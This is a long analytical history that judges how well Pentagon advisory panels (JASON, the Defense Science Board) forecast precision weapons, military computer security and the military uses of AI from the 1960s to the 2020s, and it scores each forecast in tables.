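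The task force was not disinterested either. According to Van Atta and his co-authors, its members included Robert Whalen of Martin Marietta, a company whose missile was one of the options the group was considering. The Defense Science Board's list of past members also includes Malcolm Currie, George Heilmeier and William Perry, who all held senior posts in Pentagon research during the 1970s. Some of the same people ran the programs and advised on them from outside at different stages of their careers.

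### Assault Breaker

DARPA began the Assault Breaker program in 1978 with strong support from Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research. He told Congress that precision weapons had "the potential of revolutionizing warfare" and would spare the United States from having to match the Soviet Union tank for tank.

The system would use radar on an aircraft well behind the front to find moving vehicles. A ground station would combine the radar data with other reports and choose a target. A missile would then fly toward the vehicles, using instruments that measured its own motion, while the radar tracked it and sent corrections. Above the target, the missile would release small munitions called submunitions. One type homed in on a tank's heat and flew into the tank. Another, called Skeet, fired a metal slug down at the tank.

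Each step depended on the ones before it. If four steps each worked 80% of the time, for example, the chain would succeed only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, worried that this made the system "fragile," but approved it because the possible gain was so large.

The tests had mixed results. Seekers that used very short radio waves to find tanks failed in 1980, and DARPA dropped them. In the last test, in late 1982, five heat-seeking submunitions each hit a different tank, though the tanks were standing still and a radar on the ground replaced the one in the aircraft. Skeet hit nothing in the final tests. Van Atta and colleagues judge that DARPA had shown the concept was technically feasible but was far from proving it would work in combat.

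The Army and Air Force then developed the parts separately, and some took decades:

| Part of Assault Breaker | What became of it | State in the 1991 war |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne radar | Became JSTARS, a radar aircraft; full production approved in 1996 | Two development aircraft took part |
| Ground-launched missile | Became the Army's ATACMS | In service, with unguided bomblets |
| Air-launched missile | The Air Force chose a stealthy cruise missile instead; the Pentagon cancelled it after its unit cost rose from $728,000 to about $2.1 million by 1994 | Not ready |
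| Heat-seeking submunition | The Army developed a successor, BAT, received a few from 2002, and cancelled the improved version and its missile in 2003 | Not ready |
| Skeet | The Air Force developed it into a cluster weapon for aircraft | Not ready |
| Radar corrections to the missile in flight | JSTARS still lacked this ability in 2003 | Not available |

DARPA's *Assault Breaker*, a short history on the agency's website, credits the program with weapons that were "ultimately fielded with high success". That description fits JSTARS and ATACMS individually, but Van Atta and his co-authors, whose work DARPA also paid for, conclude that the integrated system never emerged as planned. The Army did not want to depend on an Air Force radar, the Air Force did not want its aircraft to spot targets for Army missiles, and both services preferred to buy tanks or fighters. This resistance bore out the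 1976 task force's warning about organization.

### The Gulf War

Iraq's army had Soviet tanks and air defenses, so the Gulf War was a partial test of weapons meant for Europe. The two JSTARS aircraft flew 49 missions, detecting about 80 vehicles heading for the battle at the Saudi town of Khafji and later following Iraqi columns retreating from Kuwait City. Commanders sent aircraft to attack in both cases. The Army fired 32 ATACMS missiles at targets such as air-defense sites and supply depots, but none carried a weapon that could home in on a tank. The part of the Assault Breaker chain that found targets therefore worked in combat, while ordinary aircraft did most of the attacking that its missiles were supposed to do.

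Aircraft could do this partly because the coalition had quickly gained control of the air. Crews flew above most of the guns, found parked tanks by their heat, and hit them one at a time with laser-guided bombs. The desert war does not show that the DSB was wrong in 1976 to doubt that such weapons would be enough against an armored attack, because the board was writing about a moving army under the clouds and air defenses of central Europe.

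About 8% of the munitions used in the air campaign were guided, according to a 1997 GAO review, although television coverage had given the impression that most of the bombs were. Guided munitions accounted for about 84% of the cost. The GAO also found that the Pentagon and manufacturers had overstated how well the weapons performed. The Air Force had said that 80% of the bombs dropped by the F-117, its first stealth bomber, hit their targets, but the GAO estimated between 41% and 60%. Claims of "one target, one bomb" were even less accurate, since the targets the GAO counted as successfully destroyed had received, on average, 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones.

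The tonnage figures overstate how many bombs a target needed, because commanders often attacked a target again when they did not know that the first strike had worked. Even by the GAO's lower estimate, the F-117 did far better than unguided bombing from a similar height. But the GAO found that cloud, smoke and humidity seriously hampered laser and heat-sensing systems, as the 1976 task force had feared they would in Europe.

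The table below scores the panels' main testable statements.

| What the panel expected | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JASON, 1966: a first barrier about a year after approval | The sensor system began work after about 15 months | Hit, slightly late |
| JASON, 1966: North Vietnam would learn to cope, perhaps within months | Supplies kept moving throughout the war | Hit on direction; timing unclear |
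| DSB, 1976: the technology for finding and tracking ground forces was available | Prototypes worked in war 15 years later | Right direction, no date given |
| DSB, 1976: precision munitions of the day were not enough to stop an attack in Europe | The attack never came | Untested |
| DSB, 1976: existing Pentagon arrangements could not manage the system | The services split it up | Hit |

### What the panels missed

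The most important omission was cheap satellite guidance. The Pentagon had approved GPS in 1973, three years before the San Diego study. A bomb with a GPS receiver needs only the coordinates of its target, so it works through cloud and smoke, and nobody has to keep a laser on the target. After the Gulf War, the Air Force and Navy developed a kit that turned ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones for roughly $20,000 each. They first used it in combat over Yugoslavia in 1999.

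The Defense Science Board's declassified findings from 1976 do not mention satellite guidance, which would later make it cheap to send bombs to a set of coordinates. The task force understood the principle, because it discussed guiding glide bombs to coordinates by radio ranging. The omission is partly excusable, because the task force was mainly concerned with moving tanks, and a bomb aimed at fixed coordinates misses a tank that has driven away. The 1968 panel came closer when it asked for a common grid that could both locate troops and direct missiles. GPS later provided much of this.

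JASON's 1966 plan also left out laser-guided bombs, which the Air Force was already developing. The group had limited itself to equipment that would be available within about a year, and the bombs were not ready for combat tests until 1968.

### Was this foresight or funding?

The panels' successes with JSTARS and ATACMS are largely evidence of influence rather than foresight, since the Pentagon bought what they had recommended. The panels also have a weak claim to having originated the technology. JASON's combination of air-dropped sensors, constant monitoring and air strikes was new mainly in its scale, as JASON itself said. The Air Force developed the laser-guided bomb, and DARPA's staff and contractors worked out most of Assault Breaker. The DSB contributed in 1976 by endorsing a design that might otherwise never have been built, since DARPA had at first declined to fund it.

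But funding did not guarantee success. The Pentagon paid for homing anti-tank submunitions for more than 20 years, and the Army still cancelled the ones meant for its missile. A panel shows some foresight if it can tell in advance which funded projects will struggle, even if it also asked for the funding. The 1976 task force did this reasonably well. It was most confident about the radar, which was useful in war by 1991, and least sure about the submunitions, whose feasibility and cost it listed as open questions.

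## Computer security and cyber attack, 1970 to the present

By the late 1960s the Pentagon was starting to keep secrets on shared computers, and science panels have warned ever since that intruders could get into them. The best-known warnings came from DSB task forces in 1970, 1996 and 2013, and JASON studied the underlying science in 2010. These reports contain few dated forecasts, but their warnings can be checked against better evidence than most because the Pentagon's own testers have repeatedly tried to break into its systems.

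### The Ware report

Early computers ran one job at a time, so guards at the door could protect the data. In the 1960s manufacturers began to sell machines that switched rapidly among many users, some at distant terminals. In June 1967 the Pentagon asked ARPA, as DARPA was then called, to study how hardware and software could protect classified information on these shared machines. ARPA organized a task force under the DSB's authority. Willis Ware, a computer specialist at RAND, led it, and its members came from universities, computer companies, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.

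The Defense Science Board task force report *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) concluded that software safeguards alone "are not sufficient". According to the report, existing technology could make a shared computer acceptably secure in a closed environment, where every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line, but not in an open environment, where some users had no clearance and the terminals and lines were unprotected.

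One reason was the operating system, the software that runs a computer's programs and keeps its users' work separate. The task force considered operating systems too large and complex to test under every possible set of conditions. Even a system whose behavior depends on just 60 conditions, each either on or off, has 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion billion. Checking a million of them every second would take more than 36,000 years, and an attacker has to find only one that the designers overlooked.

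Other weaknesses lay outside the software. A maintenance worker could disable a safeguard, an eavesdropper could tap a line, and a hardware fault could turn off a protection without anyone noticing. The task force therefore wanted several kinds of protection at once, including vetted staff, encrypted lines, and logs of who had opened which files. It also wanted each computer to run a program that kept trying to break the computer's security rules. People who had not designed the system would certify it and, since nobody could prove that it would never leak, estimate the probability of a leak. A responsible official would then decide whether to accept the risk.

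The task force gave no dates or prices. It expected substantial improvement if research went well, and thought that the computer industry would eventually have to build in safeguards. Security rules still prohibited shared computers, but the task force wanted the Pentagon to relax the rules so that people could learn from experience.

The judgment about open systems proved sound in 1974, when Air Force testers found ways around the protections of Multics, an operating system designed with unusual care for security. The task force had called the need for a certifying body immediate, but the Pentagon did not open a center to evaluate the security of computer products until 1981. Ware (2000) credited the report with launching computer security within the Pentagon and eventually elsewhere.

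The task force's report might have had more influence if the Pentagon had not classified it. The task force acknowledged that everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library, but worried that readers would mistake it for official policy. DARPA declassified the report in October 1975. When RAND reissued it in 1979, Ware wrote that the classification had kept it from most civilian agencies and from industry at large. The companies that would have to build the safeguards were therefore among the least likely to have read it.

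### The 1996 warning

Over the next 25 years, the Pentagon moved much of its work into the open environment that Ware's task force had warned about. By 1996 it had over 2.1 million computers and 10,000 local networks, and it bought more than 95% of its domestic telecommunications from commercial carriers. In October 1995 it asked the DSB how to defend information systems of national importance, including those that support telephone service, transportation and finance. Duane Andrews, a former head of the Pentagon's communications and intelligence office, led the resulting task force, which included Ware.

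The best evidence came from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks. According to the *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Information Warfare-Defense* (Andrews, 1996), the agency's staff had tested 26,170 unclassified military computers by attacking them with hackers' tools. They could easily get into 3.6% directly, and into 86% by exploiting trust relationships between computers on a shared network. Users and administrators failed to notice 98% of the break-ins, and reported only 5% of those they did notice.

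These figures imply that the agency heard about only one break-in in a thousand (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). It recorded 210 real intrusions in 1995, which would suggest that about 210,000 took place. The task force estimated up to 200,000. The 210,000 figure is very rough, because it assumes that administrators noticed and reported real intruders as rarely as they did the testers. If the agency was ten times as likely to hear about real intruders, there were about 21,000 intrusions, and it still missed 99% of them.

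The task force was much more skeptical that a cyber attack would cause a catastrophe. It rejected press claims that a few individuals could easily cripple the country. Breaking into a poorly protected computer was easy, but an attack that could disrupt a nation or end a war had to produce a chosen effect at a chosen time and place. The attacker would have to know how a failure in the telephone system, for example, would spread to power and transportation. The task force could not work this out even with inside knowledge of American systems, and thought a foreign enemy would find it far harder. The variety of equipment also gave some protection, because an attack that worked on one system might fail on the next. The task force therefore rated the risk of a successful strategic attack as low "for approximately the next decade".

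The panel still considered the overall danger serious, partly because a smaller attack could matter if it came at a critical time. One briefing had identified weak points in the telephone, power and transportation systems around a major American port. An enemy who disabled them during a crisis could delay the departure of troops. Andrews's cover letter described the Pentagon's dependence on vulnerable networks as part of "a recipe for a national security disaster". Press coverage was less balanced, judging by the headline of Nextgov's *U.S. sitting duck, DOD panel predicts* (1996).

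The task force made 13 main recommendations and estimated their cost at $3.01 billion over five years, on top of the roughly $1.6 billion a year the Pentagon already spent on information security. Andrews noted that this was the third year in a row that a Defense Science Board group had given similar advice. The first of these groups' reports, *Information Architecture for the Battlefield*, came out in October 1994.

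### What the Pentagon did about it

In 2000 the Pentagon asked another DSB task force to check what had happened to the 1996 recommendations, a request panels seldom get. The new chairman, Larry Wright, had led the earlier group's panel on threats, so he was partly judging how the Pentagon had treated his own advice. The table combines the 1996 cost estimates with the findings of *Protecting the Homeland* (Wright 2001).

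| Recommendation in 1996 | Cost estimate for 1997–2001 | State by early 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Put one official in charge | $25 million | Done, with less than half the recommended funding |
| Set up centers for warning, operations and testing | $965 million | Several new organizations, with very little money |
| Make leaders and staff aware of the danger | $455 million | About a tenth of the recommended funding |
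| Study the military's dependence on civilian networks | $90 million | About a tenth of the recommended funding |
| Keep a minimum network working for essential tasks | $375 million | No significant funding |
| Train and retain specialists | $255 million | Less than half the recommended funding |

NSA teams attacked Pentagon networks in 37 exercises over three and a half years, using only tools that anyone could download. Wright reported that 99% of the attacks went undetected. This figure presumably counts separate attacks within the exercises, since one detected exercise out of 37 would be almost 3%. The task force concluded that the Pentagon could not defend itself against a sophisticated state, and predicted that such a state would attack the United States "at some future time".

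These warnings did not reach every forecaster, and a large Army technology study published in 1992 had largely overlooked information security.

### JASON's search for a science

In June 2010 the Pentagon asked JASON how cyber security could become "a more mathematical and scientific discipline", according to the briefing slides in King (2010), *Cyber Security*. The Pentagon believed that its existing methods had brought limited success and an arms race with its adversaries. It wanted to know whether cyber security had underlying principles, as physics does, that would let engineers predict which defenses would work.

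JASON said in *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) that a science of cyber-security existed but "seems underdeveloped in reporting experimental results" (quoted in Aftergood, 2010, *JASON*). This is a serious weakness, because a buyer who cannot compare tests of two defenses has little basis for choosing between them. JASON identified several branches of computer science that could help and recommended that the Pentagon support research centers at universities and elsewhere. The NSA soon began to fund university centers for the science of security.

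JASON compared network defense to the immune system in an analogy quoted by Secrecy News (2010). About 1% of human cells are lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell that fights infection, so JASON expected that defending a typical network would also take a significant amount of computing power. JASON did not forecast any attacks or estimate a budget, and this analogy was the closest it came to either. The analogy makes it plausible that defense is expensive, but it can't show how much a network's owner should spend, because bodies and networks face different attackers and a count of cells doesn't measure cost.

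### The 2013 report and its tiers of attacker

The DSB's next major study, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), dealt with how well US forces could keep fighting while under cyber attack. James Gosler and Lewis Von Thaer led the task force. It sorted attackers into six tiers, which form three pairs:

| Tiers | What the attackers can do | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Exploit weaknesses that are already publicly known | Small |
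| III and IV | Discover new weaknesses | Millions of dollars |
| V and VI | Create weaknesses, for example by tampering with products before delivery | Billions of dollars |

Attackers in the highest tier can also combine hacking with spies and military force. A defense that works against one tier may be useless against another. For example, prompt software updates and careful password rules can stop many attackers in the lowest tiers but do little against a state that tampered with equipment before the Pentagon bought it.

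The task force concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical systems would work under attack from the highest tier of attackers. Because it thought the Pentagon could not protect everything to that standard, it recommended securing the nuclear forces first, then a limited set of conventional forces that could still fight after a major cyber attack. Ordinary security measures would protect the rest against weaker attackers. The Defense Science Board later said that one aim of its cyber studies was to match defenses to the attacker's sophistication and the target's importance.

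The 2013 task force was more alarmed about a catastrophe than its 1996 predecessor. It thought the consequences of a cyber attack could resemble those of the Cold War nuclear threat in some ways, but it did not predict when such an attack would happen. In 2015 Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess the cyber weaknesses of its major weapon systems.

### Were the systems as vulnerable as the panels believed?

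The GAO published the most thorough public evidence in October 2018. It reviewed tests of weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017, and found that Pentagon testers had discovered serious weaknesses in nearly all the systems. In one case, two testers took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. Many of the problems were basic, such as poorly chosen passwords and unencrypted communications. One program had fixed only 1 of the 20 weaknesses that an earlier assessment had found.

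Officials in charge of some weapons told the GAO that their systems were secure and that some of the tests had been unrealistic. Testers may indeed have help or information that an enemy lacks, and a successful test attack does not show that a weapon would fail in battle. But the testers often used simple methods and tried far less than a hostile state could, and the GAO warned that the tests had covered only some of each system's possible weaknesses.

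Espionage cases have further confirmed the panels' warnings. In 2013 The Washington Post reported that a confidential version of that year's Defense Science Board study listed more than two dozen weapon designs that Chinese hackers had obtained. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had taken personnel and background-check records on about 22 million people. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to widely used network software and had entered the networks of several federal agencies.

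The panels were therefore right that the vulnerability was widespread and lasting. They deserve more credit for this forecast than for predicting missiles and guided bombs, which the Pentagon built on their advice, because foreign spies and independent auditors supplied much of the evidence for it.

### Was a catastrophic attack coming?

No known cyber attack has crippled the United States or prevented its forces from fighting. The 1996 forecast of low risk for about a decade was therefore a hit, although one decade without such an attack is too little evidence to tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk. The later warnings cannot count as false alarms, because they gave no dates and the United States has not fought a major war against a country with first-rate hackers.

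An early scare shows how far an intrusion can be from a catastrophe. In February 1998, during a crisis with Iraq, intruders got into about 500 computers that directed traffic on military networks. Officials feared an attack on the systems needed for deployment. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers from California and one from Israel.

Stuxnet, a computer program that security researchers discovered in 2010, showed that a cyber attack could destroy machinery. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, which delayed Iran's program but did not end it. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, which fits the 1996 task force's view that a precise attack takes a great deal of intelligence work.

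Russia's attacks on Ukraine are a harder test, because Russia had skilled hackers and strong reasons to use them. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within hours. In June 2017 Russian malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including some in Russia. It caused roughly $10 billion in damage, making it one of the most costly cyber attacks ever. Just before the full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's military used, but Ukraine's government and army kept working.

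These cases suggest that doing great damage is easier than controlling it, as the 1996 task force argued. Ukraine also had years of practice and a lot of foreign help, so a less prepared country might have fared worse.

AI could weaken the 1996 argument, which depended heavily on attackers lacking the skilled labor needed to study hundreds of different systems. AI can now do much of that work, so the forecast should be re-examined. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, and the hackers got into a small number of the targets. Because the aim was espionage, the campaign mainly adds to the evidence that systems are vulnerable.

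The table scores the main claims.

| What the panel expected | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ware, 1970: the technology of the day could not secure an open system | Testers defeated the protections of a leading system in 1974 | Correct claim about the present, not a dated forecast |
| Ware, 1970: industry would eventually have to supply safeguards | It did, though gradually and unevenly | Right direction, no date given |
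| DSB, 1996: low risk of a successful strategic attack for about a decade | None occurred | Hit |
| DSB, 2001: a sophisticated adversary would attack at some future time | States have spied on a large scale; none has crippled the armed forces | Right direction on a generous reading |
| DSB, 2013: critical systems might not work under attack by a top-tier state | Tests found serious weaknesses in nearly all new weapons | Supported by tests, untested in war |

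### Why did panels keep repeating the warning?

From 1970 to 2013, DSB task forces gave the Pentagon much the same message. One explanation for the repetition is that no one was responsible for fixing the problem. The 1996 task force accepted this explanation and called appointing a single responsible official its most important recommendation. The Pentagon appointed one, and Wright graded this as substantial progress. But the weaknesses remained, so the lack of a responsible official can't have been the whole cause. The official had less than half the recommended money, and a growing number of other organizations shared the work. A new military command took over the defense of the Pentagon's networks in 2010, but eight years later the GAO still found basic flaws in new weapons.

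Cost explains some failures better than others. The 1996 task force considered a completely hardened computer system prohibitively expensive, but its actual program came to about $600 million a year, or roughly a quarter of 1% of the defense budget. The Pentagon could have afforded this if it had considered it urgent. Cost also can't explain why programs left passwords unchanged, since changing a password costs almost nothing.

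Weak incentives explain more of the Pentagon's neglect of computer security. Andrews's task force observed that program managers worked hard to deliver new capabilities on tight budgets, and that the officers who would use the systems did not emphasize security. Nobody held either group responsible for the risk that a weak system created for everyone else on the network. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent $3 million in expected losses, $2.8 million of which would fall on other programs. The safeguard is worth buying for the Pentagon as a whole, but the program whose manager has to pay for it would save only $200,000.

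Poor detection weakened the incentives further, because a manager who never learns of a break-in feels no pressure to prevent the next one. Private companies had similar incentives. Ware (1970) argued in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* that the operators of commercial data banks were "necessarily profit-oriented" and might not care how clients used the data, so regulation might be necessary. The 1996 task force also doubted that market forces alone would solve the problem.

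The Pentagon's response to the Year 2000 problem supports this explanation. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that these programs would fail on January 1, 2000. The Pentagon ranked its systems by importance and repaired them in time, a process that Wright's task force recommended copying for security. The repairs were extensive and expensive, and involved many of the same computers and managers as security. But they had a fixed deadline, which security lacks, and everyone would have seen which managers had missed it. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can repair a date error once, while attackers adapt to each new defense.

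The Pentagon may also have been partly right to accept the risk. Networks made its forces more effective, and the catastrophe did not come. Ware's task force had allowed for such a choice in 1970, when it advised against keeping secrets on an open system unless officials could accept a significant risk of disclosure. But officials can justify accepting a risk only if they know how large it is. The Pentagon did not notice most of the test attacks on its own networks, so it could hardly have weighed the risk properly.

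The DSB's warnings of vulnerability were accurate but only partly effective in getting people to reduce the danger in time. This was true even in 1996, when the task force named the official who should act and estimated the cost of each step. Demonstrations seem to have been more persuasive. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, NSA staff posing as enemy hackers broke into military networks, and Wright's task force credited the exercise and a supportive deputy secretary with raising awareness. Even so, funding for awareness stayed at about a tenth of what the DSB had recommended.

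## The 1984 study of machine intelligence

In January 1983 Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, asked the Defense Science Board (DSB) to list the most valuable military uses for the powerful computers expected in the 1990s. He was especially interested in uses of artificial intelligence, which the panels of the time usually called machine intelligence. The board had already ranked AI second in 1981 among technologies that might transform defense in the 1990s, according to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs.

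### The task force and its instructions

The chairman was Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist and president of Rockefeller University. He had helped develop DENDRAL, an early AI program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. The other members included Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a major IBM operating system; Robert Everett, the president of the research organization MITRE; Charles Herzfeld, a former director of ARPA; and William Perry, who had championed Assault Breaker.

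In the terms of reference, DeLauer told the group to assume that compact supercomputers, good at both symbols and numbers, would be available by the 1990s. Their availability was one of the largest uncertainties, but the group did not need to study how anyone would build them.

DARPA requested and sponsored the study and supplied its executive secretary, Ronald Ohlander. The agency was about to spend heavily in the field the task force was advising on. It was preparing Strategic Computing, which *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar program to advance machine intelligence.

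Between May 1983 and March 1984 the group visited Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and MITRE, and heard from companies and military laboratories. In June 1983, according to the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Supercomputer Applications Meeting Minutes* (1983), the members discussed how far ahead to look. Considering only systems that could enter service within a decade would have limited them to technology that already worked but needed faster computers. They agreed with Robert Kahn of DARPA to include more radical ideas that could be demonstrated in the 1990s. Demonstration is a much easier standard to meet, since it can succeed years before a usable weapon exists.

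The final report was due in October 1983 but is dated December 1984. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) put seven applications first:

- autonomous vehicles on land, in the air and under the sea
- battle management, meaning help for commanders in assessing a battle and planning what to do
- a "pilot's associate" that would combine sensor data and take over some of a pilot's routine work
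- electronic warfare, such as planning which enemy radars and radios to jam
- ballistic missile defense
- simulation of warfare for training
- logistics, including aircraft maintenance

The board's chairman, Charles Fowler, told DeLauer's office that these uses offered "the highest military payoff". The task force had said only that they were suitable for further critical study, and its members still disagreed about whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat.

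### Expert systems and the cost of rules

The task force treated expert systems as central to the military applications. An expert system is a program meant to perform as well as a human specialist on a narrow subject by applying rules written by people. A rule for aircraft maintenance might be "if the oil pressure is low and the oil level is normal, suspect the pump". If the program's facts about an aircraft meet both conditions, it adds "suspect the pump" to those facts, which may trigger another rule, such as one that orders a spare part.

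The rules and facts make up a knowledge base, separate from the code that applies them. Specialists can therefore read the rules, and programmers can change one without rewriting the whole program. The task force saw this as an important advance, but it also thought that real military problems were far larger than anything the laboratories had attempted. It illustrated the gap with these figures, to which the last column adds the ratios:

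| | Laboratory demonstration | Life-or-death application | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the database | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| Rules | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| Response time | 1 day | 1 second | 86,400 times as fast |

If a program had to compare every rule with every item, the real application would need a computer about 8.6 billion times as fast (1,000 × 100 × 86,400). Good programs avoid most comparisons, so the requirement would be much lower. But the faster response alone would require a computer 86,400 times as fast, and the task force was counting on computers at least 10,000 times as fast.

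The task force expected the rules to be an even bigger problem than speed. Expert systems had until recently cost about $1,000 per rule, so 10,000 rules for a single application would cost $10 million, and 100,000 would cost $100 million. The task force thought the rules might cost more than the hardware and all the other software combined.

Rules took a lot of work to produce because a specialist called a knowledge engineer had to interview an expert, work out what the expert was doing, and put it into a form the program could use. Experts often cannot explain their own judgments. The task force remarked dryly that the job required "nothing more than a full rational understanding" of the behavior to be copied. Training a knowledge engineer took about six months, according to a briefing in the Defense Science Board's minutes for August 1983. The board also recorded that in July the members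 had noted that current technology limited a system to about 1,500 rules, and had guessed that the difficulty of gathering rules might limit future systems more than computing power would.

Larger systems are also harder to check, because a new rule can conflict with any existing one. A system with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules, or 4,950 for 100 rules and about 50 million for 10,000. The figure of $1,000 per rule may therefore have been too low for the systems the Pentagon wanted.

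John Cushman, a retired Army general on the task force, pointed out another problem with battle management. There were no real experts in modern war involving air, land and sea forces, because nobody had experienced it. He hoped that officers could become experts through realistic simulations, and that knowledge engineers could then turn their knowledge into rules.

The task force proposed automating the work. It wanted programs that could read and understand text and build or revise their own knowledge without constant human supervision, but it did not say when such programs would be available.

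### How the members handled their disagreement

Lederberg wrote that the group's "dissensus" was mainly about when the applications would arrive. Some members also worried that optimistic dates would distort what the Pentagon bought over the next decade. The task force did not settle on a compromise date. Individual members, some with outside co-authors, signed appendices giving their own views, each with a notice that others might disagree.

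The sharpest conflict was over the autonomous land vehicle. Herzfeld and two co-authors wrote that within ten years a vehicle could travel at up to 60 kilometers per hour and recognize roads, landmarks, and fixed and moving obstacles. They said it could scout routes in enemy territory with little danger to soldiers. Brooks replied in a letter, also in the appendices, that such a vehicle was "of most doubtful cost-benefit utility, if it could be built". He thought machine vision was so far from what the task required that nobody could describe a credible path to it.

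The two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. At the June 1983 meeting, a briefer had estimated that existing computers could drive a vehicle at about one mile (1.6 kilometers) per hour. To reach 60 kilometers per hour, the vehicle would have to go about 37 times as fast. The expected 10,000-fold improvement in computing power would be more than enough if the vision software already worked and was merely slow. Brooks thought that researchers did not yet know how to write it, and the main report supported him by warning readers not to assume that anyone knew exactly how to give the vehicle adequate vision.

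Everett objected on more practical grounds, asking how engineers could build a tank with no crew if they could not yet build a successful one with two. They were finding it difficult to reduce the crew from four to three. He favored replacing junior staff in routine jobs first and leaving the commander's decisions until last. Brooks agreed, and thought battle planning was a particularly poor choice for an early project.

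Two other appendices disagreed about hardware. Ohlander, DARPA's program manager, and two co-authors argued that single processors were approaching their physical limits and that the future lay in parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors. Brooks argued that the most useful development for defense in the 1990s would be a cheap, standard microcomputer 10 to 100 times as powerful as the chips of the day. He wrote that the armed forces could have it in weapons and support equipment by the early 1990s, and that nobody expected AI breakthroughs to be in wide use by then.

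Because the members signed their appendices, readers can still tell who expected what and score each member separately. But the signed appendices also let readers pick the forecast that suited them. DARPA could cite the whole task force's view that its three test projects (the land vehicle, the pilot's associate and naval battle planning) were "absolutely right" choices, even though Brooks had dismissed two of them in a letter near the back. Fowler did tell the under secretary's office that the members disagreed widely about the rate of progress, and urged it to read several of the appendices.

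Optimistic forecasts were still more prominent in public. In June 1985 the head of the Air Force's main computing laboratory predicted "absolutely amazing" demonstrations of battle management within a few years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*.

### What became of Strategic Computing

DARPA built its program around applications partly for political reasons. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts that Kahn thought it foolish to promise specific applications when the technology was so uncertain. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director and the task force's sponsor, believed the agency needed such promises to get a larger computing budget. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that Cooper thought the phrase "technology base" meant little to people outside computing. The applications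 therefore reflected what would attract money as well as what researchers expected to achieve.

The land vehicle improved, but slowly. In 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometer at roughly 3 kilometers per hour, and by 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometers per hour on a paved road. Shadows and changing light interfered with its vision system. On rough off-road terrain, it managed about 3 kilometers per hour. DARPA ended the project soon afterward.

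A German team did much better on roads. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's van drove itself at 96 kilometers per hour on an empty motorway, and in 1994 one of his cars drove in traffic near Paris at up to 130, with a person ready to take over. Herzfeld's speed was therefore achievable within ten years, and Brooks was too pessimistic when he called the research problem not yet ripe. But no army had a vehicle that could scout enemy territory by itself. In DARPA's 2004 race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of desert, the best entry covered less than eight. The winner of the 2005 race averaged about 31 kilometers per hour.

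The other applications had mixed results. Contractors demonstrated the pilot's associate in simulators by the early 1990s, but it did not enter service in fighters. For battle management, the Pacific Fleet's headquarters used an expert system to help staff reassign ships when one became unavailable. This was close to the routine staff work Everett had wanted to automate first.

In logistics, a planning program called DART helped schedule transport for the Gulf War. The Pentagon was also interested in smaller systems, and *Guide for the Management of Expert Systems Development* (Kameny, Khan and colleagues, 1989) catalogued the Pentagon's logistics applications. For training, DARPA linked more than 200 simulators so that crews at different bases could fight each other. That project depended much more on cheap microprocessors and networks than on AI.

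Meanwhile, the commercial market for expert systems collapsed. Many companies had bought specialized computers designed for LISP, the main AI programming language. From 1987 ordinary workstations could do the same work for less, and most of the companies that made the specialized machines failed. This supported Brooks's expectation that standard hardware would win. DARPA also cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s.

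The rules were as troublesome as the task force had feared. XCON, which the computer maker Digital used to configure customers' orders, was the best-known commercial success. It grew to about 10,000 rules by the end of the 1980s, and its staff had to keep rewriting many of them as products changed. Douglas Lenat, who had briefed the task force, began a project called Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense. Its staff entered millions of facts and rules over several decades, but Cyc did not acquire anything like a person's general understanding. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, suggests that many of the program's goals were premature.

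| What the task force or its members expected | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules might cost more than everything else | Rules proved expensive to write and maintain | Right direction, no date given |
| Herzfeld: a land vehicle with a speed of up to 60 km/h and effective vision within ten years | Experimental cars did this on roads; no military scout vehicle could | Hit on a generous reading, false alarm on a strict one |
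| Brooks: powerful standard microcomputers in military equipment by the early 1990s | Commercial microprocessors spread through the armed forces | Hit |
| Brooks: no wide use of AI breakthroughs by then | A few systems were in use, mostly for planning and maintenance | Hit |
| Ordinary computer designs would reach fundamental limits by about 1990 | Single processors kept getting much faster until about 2004 | Right direction, about 15 years early |

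### Can a forecast be right about the uses and wrong about the method?

By 2026 several of the seven applications had arrived or nearly arrived, by a different method. Driverless taxis operate in American cities, and AI software has flown an experimental fighter and helps military staffs find targets. These systems depend heavily on learned models, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its output fits a large set of examples, so programmers don't write the rules for tasks such as recognizing a pedestrian.

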